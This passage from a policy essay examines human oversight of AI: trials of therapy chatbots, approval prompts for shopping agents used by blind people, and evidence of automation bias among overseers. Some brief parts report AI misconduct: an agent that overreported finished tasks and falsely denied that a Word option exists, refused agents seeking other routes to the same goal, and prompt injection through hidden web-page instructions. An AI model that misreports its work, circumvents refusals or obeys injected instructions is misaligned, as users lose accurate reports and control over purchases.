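Better evidence comes from Therabot, a chatbot that Jacobson and his colleagues at Dartmouth built and trained on therapy dialogues written by experts. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes a trial of 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot and put the other 104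 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports depression results on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

| Time since the start | Fall in score with Therabot | Fall in score on the waiting list | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
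| 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

Dartmouth publicised a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms among Therabot's users, but people on the waiting list improved by more than half as much without the chatbot. The difference is still substantial. Therabot's users also improved more on anxiety and concerns about their weight.

A waiting list is a reasonable comparison for someone whose realistic alternative is no treatment, and almost three quarters of Therabot's users were receiving none. But the participants knew which group they were in, and this may have influenced how they rated their own symptoms. About 60% had at least a bachelor's degree, and the study lasted only eight weeks. The trial also didn't test whether Therabot works as well as a therapist, although Jacobson called the results comparable to those of standard outpatient therapy.

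Trained staff checked every reply after Therabot had sent it. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 27,000 in total, so staff intervened about once per 1,000 messages. If 100,000 people used such a chatbot and needed help at the same rate per person, staff would have to step in about 14,000 times over safety.

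The trial therefore tested only a chatbot with human monitors. Michael Heinz, who led the study, said in March 2025 that no generative AI was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health care. Illinois would forbid therapists to offer their clients even the monitored version.

This kind of monitoring could still save a lot of professional time. If a reviewer needs 20 seconds per reply, 260 replies take about an hour and a half. Participants used Therabot for about six hours on average, so one reviewer could cover roughly four times as many people as a therapist who spent six hours with each.

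### A larger trial with lighter monitoring

A 2025 trial in Israel used much less human labour. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks with an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Their 2026 paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support*, appears to describe the same trial with 977 participants. It reports that software flagged signs of acute distress and licensed clinicians reviewed only the flagged conversations.

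On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, the AI group ended about two points better off than the group therapy and waiting list groups, mostly because those two got worse. The AI group's average fell from 7.22 to 6.31, while the other two averages rose from about 7.5 to almost 8.7. For anxiety, group therapy did no better than the waiting list, so beating it doesn't show that the AI can match an effective therapist. For depression, the AI did better than the waiting list but not clearly better than group therapy.

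The students had mild symptoms on average, and the researchers excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders. The results are therefore most relevant to someone with mild anxiety who can't get an appointment. They provide little evidence about how well lighter monitoring would protect someone who is psychotic or close to suicide.

### What chatbots have done to people in crisis

Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* describes a test in which a user told a therapy chatbot about losing a job and asked about tall bridges. The chatbot expressed sympathy and then named a bridge, missing the possible suicide risk. MindSite News' *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois* (2025) mentions reports of chatbots encouraging delusions.

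The most serious allegations concern deaths. A 2024 lawsuit alleged that chatbots on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, drew a child into an exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts before he killed himself. Some of the platform's characters present themselves as therapists, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over his death (Faegre Drinker, 2025). As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026).

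These cases show that the danger is serious, but not how common it is. They also don't show that products like Therabot or Ash are as dangerous as Character.AI or ChatGPT. The Illinois ban applies equally to tested, monitored therapy chatbots and untested ones.

A distressed user may also be unable to spot bad advice, whereas a blind passenger usually finds out that a taxi has left her at the wrong corner. Someone who believes his neighbours are spying on him may feel relieved when a chatbot agrees, and someone with severe depression may find a hopeless answer convincing. Linda Michaels, a Chicago psychologist, told MindSite News that a human therapist can "question and challenge" as well as validate.

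Telling users they are talking to AI, as Utah requires, helps with only part of this problem. It could counter deception such as the fabricated licence numbers that the Consumer Federation of America found therapy characters giving out. But a user who knows he is talking to software can still trust its claims about his neighbours.

User satisfaction is weak evidence of safety for the same reason. In a survey of people aged 12 to 21, about 13% had asked generative AI for mental health advice, and 93% of those found it helpful, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025). Most may well have received good advice, but a user whose chatbot had confirmed a false belief might also call the advice helpful.

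Bob Morgan, who sponsored the Illinois law, also objected to "unqualified chatbots with no malpractice liability", according to the Washington Examiner's *Illinois becomes first state to ban AI therapy*. Lawmakers could make developers liable instead, but a patient in crisis needs a person or system that detects the danger and gets him help.

### Do people turn to ChatGPT instead?

Slingshot argued that Illinois had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots alone. In IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, the legal scholar agreed that people in Illinois can still have therapy-like conversations with ChatGPT. The Act probably doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot that nobody offers as therapy, although its definition of therapy is broad enough to leave some doubt. McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are also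 trying to get key products exempted from new state chatbot laws.

The survey of young people shows that many already ask generative AI for this kind of advice, so switching would be easy. But no published study appears to compare chatbot use in Illinois before and after the law, so the claim that the ban pushes people to ChatGPT is plausible but untested.

One trial offers some evidence of how well ChatGPT would serve those who did switch. Kuta and colleagues randomly assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, to ChatGPT or to no intervention for three weeks. Both chatbots reduced depression scores by just under half a standard deviation compared with no intervention. The trial was too small to rule out a meaningful difference between them, and it excluded people in psychiatric treatment. Someone with mild depression might therefore lose little by switching, but the trial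 can't show which product is safer in a crisis.

The ban's effect on safety depends on how many people switch from therapy apps to general chatbots and how much more dangerous those chatbots are. Suppose 1,000 people in Illinois would have used a therapy app that seriously harms 0.2% of its users, and that ChatGPT seriously harms 0.5% of people who use it for the same purpose. The app would have seriously harmed two people. If more than 400 of the 1,000 switch to ChatGPT, the ban increases serious harm from chatbots. If the two products are equally dangerous, the ban cannot increase that harm, but some people may still get worse because they go without any support.

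State suicide statistics probably couldn't settle the question, because one withdrawn app has too few users to visibly change the figures in a state of more than 12 million people. OpenAI could compare how often people in Illinois and in similar states without a ban discussed their mental health with ChatGPT before and after August 2025. But ChatGPT has so many users that people switching from Ash might not noticeably change those figures either.

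A more direct method would be to follow the people whom Ash turned away. Independent researchers could ask them whether they found a therapist, used another chatbot or went without help, then track their symptoms and any crises for a year. The researchers would need to compare them with similar people in a state where Ash stayed available, because people often look for an app when they feel worst and many would improve anyway.

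## AI agents that must ask their user before acting

Illinois requires a licensed professional to conduct AI therapy, whereas an AI agent that shops or fills in forms usually needs approval from its user. User approval doesn't depend on scarce professionals, but users can give it only if they can find the confirmation prompt, understand it and answer before it expires.

### One purchase and its prompts

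How often an agent stops to ask depends mostly on its developer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, describes four arrangements. In the first three, a person approves every action, only significant ones such as payments, or only critical ones such as payments above a set amount. In the fourth, the agent acts alone, with at most an audit afterwards.

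Suppose a blind woman in Spain asks an agent to buy the cheapest sweetened sparkling water from an online shop. The request is adapted from *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of blind and low-vision people using agents. An agent on a cautious setting might stop to ask her five times before the bank makes its own check.

| Step | What the user must do | Who decides that she must |
| --- | --- | --- |
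| Open the shop's website | Allow the agent to use the site | The developer |
| Sign in | Take over and type her password | The developer; Singapore's guidance suggests it |
| Choose a product | Pick a flavour if several cost the same | The developer |
| Enter the delivery address | Allow the agent to share it | The developer |
| Place the order | Approve the purchase | The developer; Singapore's guidance recommends it |
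| Pay | Prove her identity to the bank | EU law, unless an exemption applies |

Typing the password herself keeps it from the agent, but it returns her to the kind of web page she wanted the agent to handle. Choosing a flavour differs from the other steps because she is stating a preference, not giving permission, and the agent can't do the job properly without knowing that preference.

EU consumer law requires an online shop's order button to make clear that pressing it creates a duty to pay. That rule dates from 2011, when customers pressed the button themselves, and it is less clear how it applies when an agent presses it.

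### Which actions need approval

Singapore has an unusually specific list of actions for which AI agents should wait for a person's approval. The list is guidance for organisations, according to the digital ministry's launch notice, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. EU law has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the Act's ordinary rules for AI systems apply to them, but describes the Commission's thinking as preliminary.

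The legal scholar Christoph Busch wants EU consumer law to require purchase interfaces designed for agents, according to *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a bill by US Senator Mark Warner, would give people the right to have agents act for them on large online platforms.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Agent actions that need a person's approval |
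| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore's framework | Guidance | High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or final decisions in healthcare; irreversible ones, such as deleting data for good, sending messages or paying; unusual behaviour; anything the user has chosen, such as purchases above a set amount |
| EU AI Act | Law, but the high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | No list specific to agents; Article 14 requires confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification |
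| EU strong customer authentication | Law, binding on payment companies | Logging in to a payment account online, starting an electronic payment, and other remote actions that carry a risk of payment fraud |
| Busch's proposal | Academic proposal | Purchases, cancellations and withdrawals from contracts, through interfaces with built-in confirmation |
| AI AGENT Act | Bill in a Senate committee | Appointing the agent, and letting it pass its authority to another company or its AI |

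No measure in the table requires a private user to approve every step. If an agent asks for approval ten times during one purchase, its developer probably chose that setting and could change it without a new law. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* argues that Europe's technical standards should spell out how the duty of human oversight applies to agents, which could give developers firmer instructions.

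IMDA recommends blocking an action by default when the approval system fails, for example because nobody can reach the human supervisor. That makes sense for a company's payroll but could work badly for disabled people. If a shopping agent treats a user with a tremor as unreachable because she can't press the approval button in time, her order never goes through.

IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from the norm and tracking how quickly people respond, since very short times may mean that they have stopped reading. A reviewer who uses a screen reader might take unusually long over every prompt for reasons unrelated to her care or skill. An employer should compare her times with her own earlier ones.

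The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, could affect how agents' permission prompts look. Article 10 would forbid traders from designing online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). That might cover a prompt with a large button for permanent permission and a hidden one for refusal. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal would adequately protect people who use AI agents.

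### The bank's check and its accessibility duties

EU payment rules already make one approval step compulsory. Before an online payment, a bank must normally carry out strong customer authentication, which means checking two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as her fingerprint. The bank must also show her the amount and the recipient, and her approval is valid only for those.

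The bank can skip the check for some payments, such as those of up to €30, although it must ask again after a few of them, and those to recipients the customer has put on a trusted list. It can also skip the check for repeat payments of the same amount to the same recipient, once she has approved the first. So our shopper would probably not have to approve a €2 bottle of water, or a weekly order at a fixed price. The exemptions limit how much money is at risk without approval, which is a more useful principle for agents than asking at every step.

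Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required banks to provide identification, security and payment methods that disabled people can perceive, operate and understand. Information about banking services must not exceed an upper-intermediate reading level. Online shops must meet similar requirements for identification and payment. Very small service businesses are exempt, and some older contracts and equipment need not comply until 2030.

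In 2023 the Commission proposed going further by requiring payment companies to offer an approval method that suits disabled people, older people and those with few digital skills, and that doesn't depend on owning a smartphone. A bank that replaces text messages with an app can shut out customers who have no smartphone, even if the app is accessible.

The Accessibility Act does not mention AI agents. An agent inside a bank's or shop's app would probably fall under the duties for that service, but a general-purpose agent might not. In that case, a blind customer could have a legal right to an accessible check from her bank but not to an accessible prompt from the agent that chose the goods.

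### What happened when blind people used agents

Most agents are designed for users who can see, as were the car screens that blind riders complained about to the American Foundation for the Blind. In a field study, Peng and colleagues asked four blind or low-vision people to use an agent for a week. The participants gave it 638 instructions, 576 of which were requests it could in principle carry out, on 40 websites and services.

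The agent reported finishing 84% of those 576 tasks, but some of those reports were wrong. About 13% of the tasks had several equally good answers, such as several hotels tied for the lowest price, and the agent picked one without telling the user about the others. When one participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, the agent didn't mention that other flavours cost the same or that some had better ratings.

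*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) followed eight blind people for three weeks. The researchers had to build a version of an agent that worked with screen readers, because existing agents often required users to watch the screen. The participants gave it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs, mainly Microsoft Office. The agent fully completed 52.5% of the commands, partly completed 34% and failed at the rest. When it stopped partway, it had done about two thirds of the necessary steps on average.

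That agent ran on GPT-5, which newer models have overtaken, so the success rate should be higher now. The kind of mistake it made matters more here. It wrongly told one user that Word had no option for the page margins she wanted, which a sighted person could have checked by opening the menu. Some participants also avoided banking, passwords and personal documents, so the study provides little evidence about the tasks for which approval matters most.

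These studies covered only blind and low-vision people. A design that works well with a screen reader could still fail someone whose tremor makes the button hard to press, or someone with dementia who forgets what she agreed to.

### How long ten prompts take

*A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) compared eight blind or low-vision people with eight sighted people on 60 common computer tasks, done without an agent. The blind and low-vision group averaged 211 seconds a task, 2.28 times as long as the sighted group. If answering a prompt also takes them 2.28 times as long, ten prompts add the times below. The seconds per prompt for a sighted user are assumptions.

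| Sighted user's time per prompt | Ten prompts, sighted user | Ten prompts, screen-reader user | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | 50 seconds | 1 min 54 s | 1 min 4 s |
| 10 seconds | 1 min 40 s | 3 min 48 s | 2 min 8 s |
| 20 seconds | 3 min 20 s | 7 min 36 s | 4 min 16 s |

At 10 seconds, the ten prompts take a screen-reader user 228 seconds, which is longer than she would need to do an average task from the study by hand. Buying groceries usually takes longer than those tasks, so the agent might still save her time. Two prompts would take her about 46 seconds.

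The factor of 2.28 comes from whole tasks, so it may not apply to a single prompt. A short, well-designed prompt might take a blind user hardly any extra time, but a bad one could take far more. If the screen reader doesn't announce the prompt, she may wait several minutes before realising that the agent has stopped for her approval.

### Do people read the prompts?

Sighted users often don't read permission prompts carefully. Before testing a new permission system, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed the 16 participants, who all used AI agents. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" to make prompts go away. With such a small sample, the true share of careful readers could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 46%. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found similar behaviour among software practitioners, who described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes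 skipping the review when they were short of time.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent do everything without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the 290, the prompt didn't give users enough information to make a real decision. For example, a prompt might show a routine-looking command that runs a script, but not what the script would do. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often agents that act without asking cause trouble.

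These problems also occur with other software. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research which found that few people paid attention to permission screens when installing apps. Agents make careful review even harder because the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent then carries out, and an agent that is refused may look for another way to reach the same goal.

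Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of agents weakens the skills people need to supervise them. If they are right, adding more approval prompts would make supervision worse as well as slower. Their paper draws mostly on research into other kinds of automation. They would keep human oversight but with fewer, better-timed interruptions, and with training and rest for the people who do the checking.

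Blind users may be more careful than the programmers in these studies. In *A11y-CUA Dataset*, blind and low-vision participants consistently waited for the screen reader to finish and then repeated an action to make sure it had worked. But they were checking their own work, so this is weak evidence of how carefully they would review an agent's repeated requests for approval.

Developers can make agents ask less often in several ways. They can run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this cut the number of permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming agent, by 84%. Developers can also have the agent ask the user to approve a whole plan. This could help with shopping, where a sandbox can't help much because a purchase has to reach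 the outside world. The user would agree once to the shop, the product and a maximum price.

According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Michael and Roesner examined 21 research proposals and five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on automated review they can't inspect. The system tested in *Options, Not Clicks* lets users set boundaries instead, such as allowing emails only to addresses at one company. Participants gave limited permissions 3.5 times as often with it as with ordinary prompts.

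### Why a blind user may need confirmation more

If an agent puts 12 bottles in the basket instead of two, a sighted shopper can see the mistake, but a blind shopper may depend on the agent to tell her. Removing the confirmation could take away her only chance to catch the mistake before she pays. Returning the order may also be harder for her, and many disabled people have little money to spare while they wait for a refund.

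Scammers can also hide instructions in a web page that trick an agent into buying something or revealing personal data, a technique known as prompt injection. Davis Wright Tremaine, an American law firm, points out that sellers may try to influence agents in this way. A user who can't see the page is less likely to notice something odd.

The best evidence for pausing comes from Peng and colleagues, who built Morae, an agent that stops when the user's preference is unclear, describes the options and lets the user choose. Ten blind or low-vision people completed more tasks with Morae than with OpenAI's Operator or an agent that never paused. They also ended up with choices that suited them better and felt more in control. So pauses can help the people whom badly designed prompts exclude, although Morae's pauses were mostly questions about what the user wanted, not requests for permission.

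A confirmation before payment can easily be worth the time. Suppose one purchase in 50 contains a mistake that costs €40 to fix, and a screen-reader user takes 23 seconds to complete a final confirmation. If she catches every mistake, confirming saves her an average of 80 cents a purchase, or about €125 per hour spent confirming. If she misses half of them out of habit, it still saves about €63 an hour. A prompt for permission to open the shop's website takes just as long and would prevent almost none of these mistakes.

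The confirmation must contain reliable information, though. If the agent misreads the price and writes the prompt itself, it will repeat the wrong price and the user will approve it in good faith. The bank's check is safer here because the amount and recipient come from the payment itself, but it can't show her that the agent ordered lemon instead of orange.

A blind user who approves a payment without being able to check the prompt properly may also be left responsible for the loss. EU law generally requires a bank to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, but a payment that she approved through the bank's own check is much harder to reclaim.

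### Summaries, limits, undo periods and supporters

Fewer prompts need not mean less protection. Each safeguard below covers different mistakes.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An accessible summary before payment | A wrong product, price or address | The summary is wrong, or the user approves it by habit |
| A spending limit | A large loss | Small mistakes, repeated often |
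| An undo period | Mistakes that the user notices later | Scams, and goods that nobody will take back |
| A supporter chosen by the user | Scams and confusing choices | The supporter is slow, absent or dishonest |

In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) argue that people can oversee AI effectively only if they get information in plain language and a form they can use. The paper proposes a design but reports no results from users. The main web accessibility guidelines, WCAG 2.2, already contain relevant rules. Screen readers should be able to announce a status message without the user having to look for it. Users should generally be able to turn off or extend a time limit, and most buttons should be at least 24 pixels wide and high.

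The same guidelines call for at least one of three safeguards on purchases: the customer can reverse the transaction, the website checks her entries for errors and lets her correct them, or she can review and confirm the order before it is final. A website that offers either of the first two doesn't have to ask for confirmation. So a developer who replaces some prompts with a real chance to undo is following an established idea in accessible design.

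EU law gives online shoppers 14 days to cancel most purchases of goods. This right doesn't cover hotel bookings for particular dates or food that spoils quickly, and the customer usually has to pack and post the goods back. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that an agent tell the user in advance whether she can undo an action. The agent could then ask for confirmation only if she can't.

A spending limit suits routine shopping, but it works best when it is enforced outside the agent. IMDA advises developers to build firm limits into the system instead of relying on instructions, which an agent may misread or ignore. A prepaid card holding €30 would stop an agent from spending €300, even if a scam website had taken control of the agent. Changing the limit should still require the user's own approval, or a scammer could ask the agent to raise it.

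A trusted supporter may be the best option for someone who can answer a prompt but struggles to judge it, such as a person with dementia or a learning disability. In supported decision-making, the supporter explains the choice and the person still makes it, whereas under guardianship someone else decides. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires governments to provide access to support with decisions.

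An agent could message the supporter when a payment is unusually large and wait until the user and supporter have talked. But the user should choose which purchases her supporter sees, since she may not want her son to know everything she buys. Relatives also sometimes steal, and letting the supporter delay a payment but not make one or change the recipient would reduce that risk. If supporters were compulsory, people with nobody to ask would face the same shortage of overseers that patients face when the law requires a specialist.

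A prepaid card and the right to return the purchase are probably enough protection when an agent buys a €2 bottle of water. A user booking a €900 flight would do better with one clear summary of the dates, passenger name and total price, and perhaps a call to her sister.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Warner's bill would regulate how AI agents behave between prompts but would not require users to approve each step. *AI AGENT Act*, his office's summary of the bill, describes agents that act with a duty of loyalty to their users and compete on equal terms with those of the largest technology companies.

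Under the draft that Warner released on 29 June 2026, a platform with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers would have to let a user appoint an agent to manage her purchases, posts and account settings on the same terms as if she managed them herself. The user could withdraw that authority through a method that is "transparent" and "easily implementable". The method would meet neither requirement for a blind user unless it worked with her screen reader.

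The agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against her instructions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person. A company could not escape these duties through its terms of service or by getting the user to consent, so it couldn't defend a bad purchase just by pointing out that she had clicked "yes" on a prompt.

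The agent would also have to record its actions as it takes them and give the user those records on request. A blind user could then review a purchase at her own pace. Companies that offer agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which could remove those that break the rules. Independent bodies could certify agents, and the FTC would presume that a certified agent met its duties unless someone showed otherwise.

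In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that anyone can yet enforce much of this. Goodman argues that even a company willing to comply may not fully control its agent, and that reliable records of why an agent acted as it did are not available now. When several agents work together, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them.

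This objection is strong against records of an agent's reasons but weaker against records of its actions. A list of what the agent bought, from whom and for how much is quite easy to keep and would uncover many mistakes, but it might not reveal disloyalty. If an agent repeatedly picks one brand of water, the list doesn't show whether the brand paid to be picked. Certification has the same weakness, because the tests behind a certificate might not detect disloyalty either.

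Goodman also points out that an agent must know what the user wants before it can be loyal to her. Shoppers care about price, quality, ethics and status, which often conflict, and an agent's innocent wrong guess about these preferences can look like favouritism. The arbitrary choices in Peng and colleagues' field study show how easily this could happen. Asking the user about her preferences, as Morae does, would prevent some of these disputes.

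Goodman thinks the bill may rely too much on the FTC's independence, especially in deciding which agents to register. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies, so an administration could perhaps favour its allies' agents or obstruct a critic's.

The bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally commit its user to a contract, or whether the user, the seller, the platform or the agent's provider pays for an agent's mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for a good hotel in New York and gets a far more expensive room than she expected. Someone who relies on an agent for most of her shopping would face that uncertainty much more often than someone who uses one occasionally.

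Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. It is pending in the US Senate Commerce Committee, which may change it considerably.

Goodman's last concern, which she doesn't hold against the bill, is that shopping makes people weigh their values and form new preferences, and someone who leaves it all to an agent may lose some of that ability. A blind person who can't use a shop's website may not be doing this now, if a relative orders her groceries. An agent that reads out the flavours and waits for an answer would give her more say in what she buys, provided she can hear the question and has time to reply.

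## What could stand in for the human

A safeguard that replaces a human overseer has to match what overseers do in practice, which may be much less than the law intends. A professional who must sign off on software's output is supposed to notice its errors. Researchers have tested whether people do mainly by giving them bad advice and counting how often they follow it.

### How often overseers catch mistakes

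Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so having a clerk click "approve" may satisfy them. Others leave the final decision to a person, and the strictest require that person's involvement to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies require. He also argues that the policies do harm, because a nominal overseer makes faulty software look safe and takes the blame when it fails.

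Having a reviewer can still be much better than having none. Michigan's unemployment agency used software that accused people of fraud and began taking their wages and tax refunds without anyone checking. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that 44% were wrong when a person reviewed the case. The reviewers probably stopped many false accusations, but they also let many through.

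Doctors make the same kind of mistake, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. The doctors given flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

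About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss for a doctor who read a wrong suggestion was probably larger than 14 points. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without advice, so some of the gap may come from the help the other group received. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without advice. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been without any.

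Experience protects people only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale. The radiologists believed that the ratings suggested to them came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong.

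| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Suppose real software rated 95 of 100 mammograms correctly. At the rates in the table, very experienced radiologists who checked its ratings would rate only about 80 correctly, because they would overrule many right ratings and accept about half of the wrong ones. This is a rough illustration, since a rating that is slightly off may not change the patient's care, and radiologists might learn to trust software that was right so often.

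*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together generally did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better than the people and to increase it when the AI was not. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 doctors in which those with access to an AI model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. If this pattern holds, required sign-off will become less useful as software improves, and may eventually add errors.

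People don't always defer to machines, though. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with a sample from West Point, the US Army's academy. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. This failure differs from the one in the medical trials, but it also makes the overseer less useful.

Overseers may also fail to stop discrimination. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from this that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The fairer AI reduced gender bias, so in this case improving the software helped more than having someone oversee it.

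### Better oversight takes more time

Weak oversight may be a reason to improve oversight instead of removing it. A reviewer who sees the software's answer first, has 30 seconds and must fill in a form to disagree will tend to agree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

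Some improvements to human oversight are simple. Green cites evidence that people work better with an algorithm if they make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends showing doctors how confident the software is and requiring them to document that they agree before a result enters the medical record. It also recommends that hospitals keep their pathologists skilled at reading tissue samples, because someone who no longer does the work can't check it.

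Other popular remedies have a poor record. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the EU law's provision on automation bias as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. But Green cites studies in which neither training nor explicit instructions to verify the machine's output eliminated people's over-reliance on it. Explanations of the algorithm's reasoning sometimes made people trust its wrong answers more.

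Green also doubts that good design can fully solve the problem. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot the algorithm's bad predictions, which is harder than their original job. Even so, Green does not want algorithms to operate alone by default.

Where a shortage of professionals already shuts people out, better oversight also means that fewer people are served. Suppose a specialist can spare two hours a week to review retinal photographs. If she takes one minute to confirm each result, she can serve 120 patients. If she forms her own opinion first and takes four minutes, she can serve only 30. Her reviews would be much more useful, but the other 90 patients would have to wait or go without. Better oversight is therefore the natural remedy where professionals have time for it, but elsewhere it makes sense to save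 their attention for the cases in which they are most likely to change the outcome.

### A substitute for each job

Lawmakers who require human oversight often assume that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both, but the combination can create new weaknesses. Crootof and colleagues call this assumption the "MABA-MABA trap", from an old engineering phrase, "men are better at, machines are better at". The three law professors disagree about how much to trust algorithms, but they agree that a lawmaker should first decide what the human is for, and they list nine possible roles. Some of these, such as slowing a process down or protecting the dignity of the person affected, have little to do with accuracy.

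The table lists the main jobs a human did, or would have done, in each of the eight cases.

| Case | The human's main job | Possible substitute | What the substitute misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed driver in California | Intervening | A car that stops safely by itself, with remote help | Many cars stopping at once |
| Monitor in a Minneapolis taxi | Intervening | Supervised winter tests first, then a safe stop and remote help | Faults that tests didn't reveal; drivers' jobs |
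| Taxi driver who helps a wheelchair user | Practical help | A ramp and automatic restraints, or an attendant | With equipment alone, help in getting out after a crash |
| Specialist who reads retinal photographs | Catching errors and bearing responsibility | Minimum accuracy, audits and developer liability | Other eye diseases; the patient's difficulty in proving a claim |
| Radiologist who screens for tuberculosis | Catching errors | A locally tested threshold, and a laboratory test for anyone flagged | People wrongly cleared; other lung diseases |
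| Doctor who approves renewals in Utah | Catching errors and bearing responsibility | Staged release, random audits and insurance | Rare serious harm; facts the chatbot never learns |
| Therapist in Illinois | Noticing a crisis and intervening | Software that alerts a clinician on duty | Crises the software doesn't recognise |
| User who approves an AI agent's actions | Consent | Spending limits, an undo period and one accessible summary | Irreversible actions; small mistakes, often repeated |

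A random audit finds mistakes only after they have been made, so it mostly helps later patients. The delay may be acceptable for a slow disease if the clinic can still call the patient back, but an audit is little use to someone who has already taken the wrong drug. Audits also need experts who keep practising. If software reads every retinal photograph for ten years, there may be nobody left with the skill to audit it, unless clinics keep paying some specialists to read photographs themselves.

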